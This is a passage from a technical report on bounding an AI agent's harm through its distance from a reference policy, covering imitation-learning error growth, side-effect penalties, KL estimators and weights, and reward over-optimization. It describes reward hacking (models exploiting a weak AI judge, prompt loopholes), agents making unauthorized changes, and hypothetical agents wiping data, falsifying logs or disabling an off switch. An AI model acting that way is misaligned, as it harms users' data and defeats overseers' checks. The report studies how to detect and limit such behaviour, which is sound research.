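Comparing actions only on the reference's demonstrations can also miss an error. Suppose the unstable machine has no noise and the reference corrects its position by choosing u = −0.2x, which turns the factor of 1.1 into 0.9. If it starts at exactly 0, it never moves, so every demonstration consists of zeros. One learner copies the correction with an added error, choosing 0.01 − 0.2x. Another always chooses 0.01. At 0, the only position in the demonstrations, both learners' actions differ from the reference's by 0.01. After 100 steps, though, the first learner is 0.1 from the reference's position and the second is 1,378 away. Comparing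 actions at the positions each learner reaches would expose the problem, because at 1,378 the reference would choose −276 and the second learner would still choose 0.01.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that closeness in actions can fail to give closeness in outcomes even in very stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert does. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner has only recorded demonstrations of H steps, doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and can't try out actions of its own.

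Even so, they construct problems of this kind where a learner can reduce its error on the expert's own states to a small ε, but its error when it acts on its own over H steps is at least a constant times 1.05^H ε, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result applies to every learning method that returns a "simple" policy, meaning one whose average action varies smoothly with the state and whose randomness is the same in every state.

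The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilizes its own system but would destabilize the other. The demonstrations look identical, so the learner can't tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the experts poorly. A smooth policy that imitates them well on the demonstrated states must make one of the systems unstable.

A one-dimensional version shows why. The factor a is either 1.1 or −1.1, and the learner doesn't know which. Near zero, a smooth policy behaves like u = kx, so each step multiplies errors by |k + 1.1| in one machine and |k − 1.1| in the other. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors is 1.1 or more.

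More complex policies can avoid this failure. One that alternates between −1.1x and 1.1x brings either machine to zero within two steps. One that picks between them at random leaves only one run in 1,024 off target after ten steps, but the error in that run is 2,656 times its original size. The random policy would therefore be a poor choice where the harm to avoid is a rare, large deviation.

In experiments on the difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary behavior cloning got worse at controlling the system during training, while its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Random actions did better than every learned policy over long runs because the system is stable if left alone. Several techniques from robotics did better than ordinary cloning, including diffusion policies, which build an action by gradually removing noise, and action chunking, in which the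 policy commits to several actions at once.

These results don't contradict Foster and colleagues, who count how often the learner and the expert disagree at all. That makes sense for a choice among commands or words. With continuous actions, a learner given 1,000 points of a smooth function can come within about 0.001 of it but will almost never match it exactly.

The problem is worse if the system is unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then grow like 2^H for any policy, including one that remembers its whole history, if the system has enough dimensions. Varied demonstrations can prevent this: if the expert's states are spread out smoothly enough, and the learner's error on them is small enough, the error from plain cloning grows at most in proportion to the horizon. In the unstable machine, for example, variation would make a learner's mistake easier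 to detect. If the correcting reference had noise of 0.1, its position would vary by about 0.23, and a learner that ignores the position would typically be off by 0.05 instead of 0.01. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies changes to the form of the actions and to the data because a better learning procedure alone can't remove the exponential growth.

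The same problem shows up in ordinary robot tasks. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on human demonstrations of simulated manipulation tasks. In several tasks, policies that executed one action at a time predicted the human's actions about as accurately as policies that executed chunks of ten, but the chunked policies succeeded much more often. On the Libero-10 benchmark, the success rate was 19.8% for single actions and 88.7% for chunks.

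The theory measures the error as a Wasserstein-1 distance ε between actions. Suppose a difference in state or action carries over to the next state at full size, and the policy's action changes by as much as its state does. If the learner's state is off by δ, its action is off by up to δ + ε, so its next state is off by up to 2δ + ε, and the error roughly doubles at every step. A policy that bases its action on an observation from k steps earlier reacts to a state with less accumulated error. Up to constants, the growth factor over 20 steps falls from about a million to 121 when k = 10. Errors also grow far more slowly if each action sets the robot's position directly, because the previous position then hardly matters. Judging outcomes from a limit on action distance therefore requires knowing how errors grow in the environment.

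### A safe reference in an unfamiliar environment

An exact copy of the reference can be dangerous if the environment changes. The policy u = −1.1x brings the machine with factor 1.1 to zero in one step. In the machine with factor −1.1, the same policy multiplies the position by −2.2 at every step, so after ten steps the machine is 2,656 times as far from zero as it was at the start. The copy's distance from the reference is still zero by every measure in this report, and the KL guarantee still holds, but it only guarantees similarity to the reference, which also fails in the second machine.

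Suppose the database agent's reference policy deletes old tables whenever the backup job reports success. This is safe on the servers where the firm tested it, but on a new server the job sometimes reports success without writing anything. There, the reference loses data in one episode in 100 instead of one in a million. A KL limit of 0.1 nat now allows the agent to lose data in up to 8% of episodes, compared with 1.2% before, but the reading on a KL monitor may not change. The firm has to measure the reference's rate of harm again wherever the environment differs, even if neither policy has changed.

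### Steps that the copier can't finish

Copying can also fail when success depends on an ability that the copier lacks. Paul Christiano gives an example in his essay *Against mimicry*. A human succeeds at stacking blocks 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks just like the human's failure. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time.

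The table shows this calculation for three robots. The Wasserstein column uses a ground metric of 1 point per second of difference in finishing time and 100 points between a finished stack and a collapse.

| Robot's behavior | Reverse KL from the human (nats) | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | 0.95 | 95 |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | 1 | 11.65 |
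| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | infinite | 0.95 | 6.65 |

Reverse KL ranks the robot that always fails closer to the human than the slow robot that succeeds 95% of the time, because the human never stacks slowly. Total variation gives both robots the same distance. The Wasserstein distance orders them sensibly, but only because its ground metric already assigns a larger distance to a collapse than to a delay of a few seconds.

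The Sudoku solver that jessicata described has the same difficulty. If an AI imitates a human's method and gets each of 50 empty cells right 90% of the time, it solves only 0.5% of the puzzles, even though it imitates the human fairly well at each cell. The post suggests "meeting halfway", where the human also adapts toward what the AI can do.

The danger is greater when an early step can't be undone. Suppose administrators move data to a new format by dropping the old table and then making 30 repairs by hand, and they almost always succeed. An agent copies the drop perfectly and gets each repair right 97% of the time. It completes only 40% of the moves, and in the other 60% it destroys the old table without producing a working replacement.

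Christiano concludes that imitation can't guarantee that an AI "never does anything you wouldn't do", because the result depends on how the system approximates a target it can't reach. He sees maximizing a score as the most obvious response, with the score based on either the outcome or a rater's judgment of the actions, although this brings back the risks of maximization. He also suggests having the AI imitate a person who uses the same controls as the AI and has help from other AI systems. This suits a designer who can still choose the reference, because the demonstrations then contain only methods that work with the agent's equipment.

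### Different actions with the same outcome

Closeness in actions can also be too strict a test. Suppose a damaged table can be restored from a backup or rebuilt from logs, with the same result. The reference uses the logs 99% of the time and the backup 1%. An agent that always uses the backup is 4.6 nats away in reverse KL, 46 times a limit of 0.1 nat. Yet an agent could wipe the data in 1.2% of episodes and stay within that limit.

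Runs of current language-model agents often contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, and Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) note in *Divergent Paths* that only a small fraction of these determines how the run ends. They converted each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which removes much of the variation in wording. They then trained simple classifiers on about 33 labeled runs of a task to predict whether other runs of that task had succeeded.

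The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random successful run above a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance. For each combination of three benchmarks and three models, the best simple classifier scored between 0.77 and 0.95. Adding the agent's private reasoning to the actions and responses didn't improve the predictions.

Gill and colleagues also trained a network that maps whole runs to a space where successful and failed runs of the same task lie far apart. Distance in this space is a ground metric learned from outcomes, and a Wasserstein distance could use it in place of the number of changed words. But the labels record only whether the agent completed its task. Unless people also labeled leaks, an agent that completes the task and leaks the customer list would count as close to one that only completes the task.

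### Measuring the change to the world

Another approach ignores actions and penalizes the change an agent makes to its environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from each reward a multiple of the deviation between the current state s and a baseline state s′. Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is

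$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';z)-R(s;z),\,0\big)$$

where R(s; z) is the probability that an agent trying its best could get from s to state z, and $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states. The measure is the average loss of reachable states, so breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one.

A database's live data and its backup can each exist or not, which makes four states. If either copy exists, the agent can recreate the other, so all four states are reachable and deleting one of two copies carries no penalty. Once both are gone, the agent can reach only the empty state, and the penalty is 0.75.

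In a small grid world, an agent had to move a box to reach its goal. The short route pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a longer one left it movable. The agent took the longer route when its penalty was based on relative reachability, but took the short one when it was penalized only for making the baseline state unreachable, because both routes made that exact state unreachable.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent a set of extra reward functions $R_i$ and penalizes

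$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where $Q_i$ is the most reward of type i that the agent could still earn after taking the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. Five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent side effects in one grid world, presumably because damage usually interferes with many goals at once. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off switch also becomes better able to achieve its goals.

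Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP with one learned extra reward function in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. They measured side effects as the Wasserstein-1 distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the arrangement that would have arisen without the agent. In the one task with random events, AUP earned 111% of the reward that ordinary PPO earned and caused 39% of the side effects. In another task, AUP removed only a quarter of the side effects, while a simple penalty for any change from the starting state removed far more but earned less reward. With a much heavier AUP penalty, the agent stopped moving.

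Both measures need a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects the agent's incentives. In a simulated sushi restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues found that comparing outcomes with the starting state led agents to take a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this stepwise baseline for the same reason.

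However, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when an agent is driving on a highway. The stepwise baseline also removes useful incentives for an agent to undo its effects. For example, an agent might open the front door to go shopping, and the wind would then knock over a vase. The penalty for opening the door is the same whether or not the agent closes it behind itself. And in a chaotic environment every action changes almost everything, so a penalty strong enough to prevent harm can also prevent the agent from doing its task.

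A trusted reference policy could be a better baseline than inaction. The measure would compare the state after the agent's action with the state after the reference policy's action in the same situation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, in which the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Either approach requires running or simulating the baseline policy.

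Choosing a reference baseline doesn't determine which changes matter. If the database example also includes a permanent audit log that either contains a certain line or doesn't, there are eight possible states. Writing the line makes half of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, while the penalty for destroying both copies of the data is still 0.75. The measure therefore penalizes one line of routine record-keeping two-thirds as much as losing all the data. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. Lindner and colleagues conclude that current measures still need some notion of value, which the designers had hoped to avoid specifying.

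### Tests that compare outcomes directly

A designer who has set a limit on actions can check whether it also limits outcomes by running both policies for at least as long as the agent will run in deployment. In the first example, the agent is 0.16 away from the reference after ten steps in the unstable machine and 0.065 away in the stable one, and either figure would look acceptable. Between steps 10 and 50, however, the deviation grows by about half in the stable machine and about 70-fold in the unstable one. Plotting the deviation against the number of steps therefore gives more warning than any single measurement. Error on recorded demonstrations can't replace this plot, as the experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues showed.

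The comparison should cover more than task success. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It listed the changes the user had authorized for each task, then used a program to replay every change the agent had made and flag any that were not on the list. Unauthorized changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the goal at nearly the same rate (87.6% and 88.1%), so comparing success rates alone would have missed that they made unauthorized changes in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs, respectively.

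Most of these violations came from ambiguous requests, where the rules required the agent to ask before acting. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorized change. The test measures whether changes were authorized, not how much harm they did, so a designer would need to add features such as the number of tables lost or records sent outside the company, and compare their rates under the agent and the reference.

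Failed runs also belong in the comparison because they can leave lasting changes in files and records. *LegacyWorld* (2026) notes this about agents that operate old office software. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds that people often can't list unrequested side effects in advance, and recommends checking each run for them in a separate pass.

A third kind of test is to find the steps that decide the outcome. In one of Lazzati and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to grasp a drawer handle and then pull. The human demonstrators paused at the handle. The single-action policy predicted their actions about as well as a delayed policy did, except around that pause, where it often went wrong.

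Researchers studying language models' written reasoning find influential steps by resampling, which means generating many continuations from a given point and seeing how the results change. With this method, *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that sentences about planning or uncertainty affected the answer more than sentences that did calculations. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that inserting text the model hadn't written had smaller and less stable effects than resampling. A probe should therefore use actions the agent produces itself. It should also cover every step, as *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) does when it tests how an intervention affects the final result, because a rule for picking suspicious steps can miss the important one.

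For an agent with a reference policy, the probe can be a handover. Let the agent choose the first t actions on a copy of the database, let the reference choose the rest, and call the average harm $J_t$. Then $J_0$ is the reference's harm, $J_H$ is the agent's, and

$$J_H-J_0=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(J_t-J_{t-1}\big)$$

Each term is the harm added by letting the agent choose one more action, so the terms add up to the whole difference in harm between the two policies. For the approver, which differs from the reference at a single command, $J_t$ jumps from one in a million to 100% at that command. For the dripper, which has a 0.08% chance of wiping the data at every step, $J_t$ climbs to 33% after 500 commands and 55% after 1,000. For the agent that fills the logs with false reports of corruption, $J_t$ would rise while the agent is still writing the reports, because a reference that takes over at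 that point reads them and deletes the data itself.

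## Estimating the distance and setting its limit

The handover test requires running both policies on a copy of the database until something breaks. Estimating KL for a language model takes much less work, because training code already has the agent's probability for every token it writes, and one pass through the reference model gives the reference's probabilities for the same tokens. But the estimate can be off by a factor of ten for rare acts, and a penalty based on a correct estimate can still have no effect on training.

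### Reading KL from samples

For an action sampled from the agent, let u be the reference's probability of that action divided by the agent's. Most training code uses one of two estimators that John Schulman described in a 2020 note:

$$k_1=-\ln u,\qquad k_3=u-1-\ln u$$

k1 and k3 both average to the reverse KL, because the average of u over the agent's own actions is 1. But k1 can be negative on a single sample, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that k1 is also very noisy. k3 is never negative and usually varies less.

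In the table, each episode counts as a single choice. The first agent wipes the data once in 1,000 episodes, and its reference does so once in a million. The second agent asks for confirmation once in a million episodes, and its reference asks half the time.

| Agent | True reverse KL | k1, usual sample | k3, usual sample | k1, rare sample | k3, rare sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipes more often | 0.0059 | −0.001 | 0.0000005 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
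| Stopped asking | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.19 | −13.1 | 499,986 |

In a batch of 100 episodes, the first agent has a 90% chance of never wiping anything, in which case both estimators give roughly zero. If it wipes something once, both give at least ten times the true value. For the second agent, k3 gives 0.19 in practically every sample, and it is unbiased only because one sample in a million has a value of half a million.

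Code can avoid sampling the token by summing the KL over the whole vocabulary at each position. This gives the first agent's 0.0059 every time, even if no wipe occurs. However, it requires storing both models' probabilities for every possible token, and vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 of them. Zhang and Ba compute the sum exactly for the k most likely tokens and estimate the remainder from one extra token drawn from the rest. With k = 32, leaving out the remainder hardly changed accuracy on their search questions (42.2% against 42.3%). This supports dropping the remainder when training for accuracy, but not when the limit is meant to catch rare acts, since those are often in the part left out.

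Even the exact sum covers only the situations that the sampled episodes reach. In the maintenance console example, the agent opens the console in one episode in a hundred and then always wipes the data. A batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of never entering the console, in which case the exact estimate is 0.014 nat instead of 0.083.

The samples must also come from the policy whose KL the code is estimating. Large training runs often break this rule by generating text with a slightly older copy of the model to save time. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 on tokens from the older copy is still a nonnegative divergence but no longer estimates KL in either direction.

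### From the estimate to the update

Training follows the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator that is correct on average can have the wrong gradient. Code can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add its formula to the loss and differentiate it directly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods for k1 and k3.

| Estimator | Placement | Gradient for reverse KL | Training |
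|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

In the second row, a team would see a sensible KL curve on its dashboard while applying no penalty. The last row is the common one, since the training method GRPO uses it, and its difference from putting k1 in the reward matters for rare acts. The gradient of k3 pushes a sampled token's log-probability down with strength β(1 − u), where β is the penalty weight. If a wipe is 1,000 times likelier than under the reference, the push is 0.999β, and at a million times it is still just under β. With k1 in the reward, the penalties are 6.9β and 13.8β. When the agent has nearly abandoned a token, u is huge and the push is upward. The gradient in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) has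 no cap on u, so one such token can dominate an update.

Shah and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on math problems. At a weight of 0.05, both models did better with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average relative gain was 6% on math and 19% on college science questions, which it hadn't trained on.

Zhang and Ba recommend the opposite. A penalty in the reward counts all later divergence against each token. They consider this unhelpful when reasoning runs are long and rewards are reliable. An earlier method with such a penalty scored 10.6% on their search questions, against 31.2% for plain GRPO. Yao and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the disagreement. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their spread, so subtracting KL from the reward first distorts what training optimizes. Shah and colleagues skipped that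 division in their main experiments. Yao and colleagues keep it and add the later divergence back afterward.

To limit harm, the penalty for an action should include the divergence that follows from it. Opening the maintenance console diverges little from the reference behavior, and most of the divergence comes after the agent is in the console. A penalty on each token separately counts only the opening's own divergence against it, while a penalty on the whole trajectory also counts the divergence from the wipe that follows.

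### Distances that samples can't measure

All of these estimators depend on knowing both probabilities. An occupancy penalty has to use a discriminator like ORPO's instead, and the discriminator's errors add to the sampling error.

Stricter measures are hard to estimate by sampling because they can depend on very rare events. Suppose the agent wipes the data once in a million episodes and the reference does so once in a trillion. This adds 1 to the chi-squared divergence, ten times a limit of 0.1, but only 0.000013 nat to the KL. A designer would need millions of episodes to see the violation. A maximum-ratio limit is even harder to check by sampling, because one unseen event can break it. It is better to enforce such a limit by construction, for example by drawing n answers from the reference and keeping the best.

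### Weights, targets and budgets

With a fixed weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference's odds of choosing one behavior over another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where Δ is the extra reward the first behavior earns. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the penalized objective falls short of its maximum by exactly β times the KL divergence from the current policy to this best one. Training therefore keeps moving the agent toward the best policy, so a weight that looks safe early in a run may not be safe later.

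The next table assumes that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and that, because of a flaw, a wipe also earns 1. The reference answers correctly 10% of the time and performs a wipe once in a million episodes.

| Weight β | Correct answers | Episodes with a wipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | about 100% | 99.999% |
| 0.001 | about 100% | about 100% |

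A weight of 0.2 works well here, but if the flaw gave 3 points instead of 1, the agent would wipe the data in 77% of episodes. Developers often use weights near the bottom of the table. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.04 and 0.001 in different baselines. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards, but at 0.001 the penalty for always wiping would be only 0.014 points.

An adaptive weight, which is adjusted to keep the KL near a target, can react too slowly. Starting from 0.001, a rule that doubles the weight after each update would need seven updates to pass 0.1, and the agent could learn the hack before then. The target can also be too high. With a target of 10 nats and the one-point flaw, the weight would settle near 0.067, and the agent would wipe the data in 76% of episodes.

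*REVA-PO* (2026), a method for writing chest X-ray reports, sets the penalty weight for each response separately, based on the response's score and how uncertain the reference was. The stated reason is that a fixed weight can penalize useful exploration too much and harmful drift too little. But if the reward is flawed, any rule that lightens the penalty on high-scoring responses would also lighten it on responses that exploit the flaw.

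Setting a hard budget doesn't require guessing the size of the reward. Since both models' probabilities are available before the agent acts, code can compute the exact KL of the next action, subtract it from the remaining budget, and blend the agent's probabilities with the reference's whenever the budget would run out. Cohen and colleagues built something similar into their network. If the total stays within the budget on every path, the average does too. But the reference has to run alongside the agent in deployment as well as in training.

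### What KL predicted about over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgments were too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth and trained smaller proxies on its comparisons. They then optimized against the proxies by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the gain in true score fitted

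$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. True quality rises, peaks and then falls. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the whole gain has disappeared by 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n sampling, and by about 7.4 times the peak's KL for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

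KL predicts over-optimization well within a single method but not across methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score. Best-of-n sampling stays close to the reference, and its KL, ln n − (n − 1)/n, grows slowly with n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the last one, and without a KL penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot and add little KL.

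Agents with the same KL from the reference can also differ in how dangerous they are. If the reference agent wipes the data in one in a million episodes, best-of-1,000 sampling, which has a KL of 5.9 nats, can raise that rate to at most one in 1,000. Another agent with the same KL could wipe the data in 48% of episodes.

In these experiments, changing the penalty's weight did not change the true score at a given KL, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. It did raise the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

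Later results are mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a reward model, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimization. By contrast, Ackermann and colleagues found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that how a model moves away from the reference matters as well as how far. In theory, resetting the reference i times has the same optimum as one penalty with weight β/i. But for a 1-billion-parameter model on a summarization task, no single weight they tried matched the resets. The model's win rate against reference summaries was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary penalty. Resets also did clearly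 better for two of the other three models, and made almost no difference for the third, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

### Why some recipes drop the penalty

Several recent training recipes omit the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 and Olmo did so for tasks with rule-based rewards, while Kimi kept it for stability. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the omission common practice and justifies it by saying that it allows less restricted updates and caused neither over-optimization nor instability. *MiMo* (2025) gives similar reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omitted the penalty because the policy and the reference together didn't fit in the memory of two graphics processors. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists four more works that report better performance with the penalty's weight set to zero.

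Other teams needed the penalty to keep training stable. In *Target Policy Optimization*, removing it made GRPO's error rise during training when the reward came only at the end of an episode, although that penalty was on distance from a recent snapshot, not a frozen reference. Zhang and Ba needed a small penalty weight to prevent collapse when they updated all of a model's parameters. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty stabilized runs that learned from text written by an older copy of the model, but heavier weights lowered performance in ordinary runs.

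There is also a theoretical reason to keep a small KL weight. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls KL regularization a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimal policy, because reward alone does not favor keeping more than one good answer. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that, without it, a policy collapses to whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. With a tiny positive weight, the policy given by the exponential formula instead keeps all the best-scoring answers, in the same proportions as the reference.

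None of these reasons concerns rare harm. Most of the recipes reward correct answers to math or coding problems, where a program checks the result and an agent has less to exploit.

### Limiting gradients and update directions

Ackermann and colleagues propose penalizing the squared length of the reward's gradient instead of the KL. If two nearly identical answers get very different rewards, the proxy reward is probably wrong about one of them, so training should settle where the reward changes slowly. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a notion of distance between answers, neither of which fits text well. The table gives their results for small models, with the win rate against reference answers to general instructions in the first column and accuracy on school math problems in the others.

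| Method | Instructions, 3B model | Math, AI judge, 1.5B model | Math, rule-based check, 1.5B model | Math, rule-based check, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% | 72.9% | 52.1% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% | 56.2% |

The gradient penalty did best in every column. The KL penalty helped a lot when the reward came from a weak AI judge, which unpenalized models in these experiments learned to exploit by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. When the reward came from a rule-based check, the KL penalty made little difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by eight points.

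Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limit the direction of updates instead. They first train the model for a few steps on clean examples and find the main directions in which its parameters change. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model, using math problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The scores below are true rewards, measured without the loophole.

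| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Every run also had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which did not stop the hacking. This is unsurprising, because such a small weight barely reduces a hacking agent's total reward, and it doesn't show that a strict KL budget would fail. The gradient penalty's failure is harder to explain, since it did so well against the AI judge. The loophole may give reward reliably, with no sharp peaks for the penalty to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor a flat region where the reward is wrong.

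Both methods limit how training changes the model's parameters. Neither provides an inequality like the one that converts a trajectory KL into a maximum wipe rate. A designer could use either to make hacking less likely during training and still need a separate limit on behavior.

### How much safety the penalty ever supplied

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping, which suggests that it supplied little safety. The totals for the harmless stylist (10 nats) and the approver that always wipes the data (13.8 nats) also suggest this, because a penalty on the total is nearly as large for a change of style as for a catastrophic decision. Fluent text that leads up to a hack can also incur only a small penalty.

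The best evidence on the other side is the AI judge column, where the KL penalty raised accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. But in most of that paper's comparisons, the researchers tuned each method's strength, and a designer who can't see the true reward can't tune a weight that way. Earlier work with a weak judge found similar hacking at weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

The two sides are partly talking about different harms. The penalty can keep an agent from drifting into frequent, visible nonsense, but holding a one-in-a-million wipe to ten in a million takes a limit of about 0.000014 nat per episode. The best-of-n experiments alone went up to 10 nats. At distances that large, the KL penalty never limited rare harms, so a recipe that drops it gives up very little protection against them.

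### Signs that a limit is failing

According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners watch the KL curve during training, and a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. Subtler failures can't be detected from the size of the KL.

One sign is divergence concentrated in a few tokens. Logging the largest log-ratio in each episode next to the total helps reveal it. The dripper, which has a small chance of wiping the data at every step, has an exact KL of only 0.01 nat at each command. But in an episode where it does wipe the data, the wipe command alone has a log-ratio of 13.6, which is visible in a sampled estimate but not in an exact average. The stylist's log-ratios never come close to that.

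Reward that rises while KL stays constant is ambiguous. The agent may have found better answers at the same distance. Or it may have returned to the reference's wording, which lowered KL by 10 nats, while approving wipes raised it by the same amount. The curves look identical in both cases, so someone has to read transcripts from before and after the rise.

An estimate can also rest on very few samples. Dividing the square of the sum of the k3 values by the sum of their squares gives a rough count of the samples that matter. For the agent that wipes the data once in 1,000 episodes, a log of 10,000 episodes with ten wipes gives a count of about 10. The average of u is another useful check, because it should be close to 1. For the agent that stopped asking for confirmation, it is 0.5 in almost any sample, because the reference puts half its probability on asking.

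The newer methods suggest looking for warning signs in the updates. Ackermann and colleagues saw the gradient's length grow as hacking began. Deng and colleagues compared the main direction of the parameter changes at steps 20 and 80, using a similarity score where 1 means the direction did not change. The score was about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a hacking run, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers. But ordinary training had already pushed the proxy reward to about 0.9 within 50 steps, so by step 80 this measurement could only confirm the hacking.
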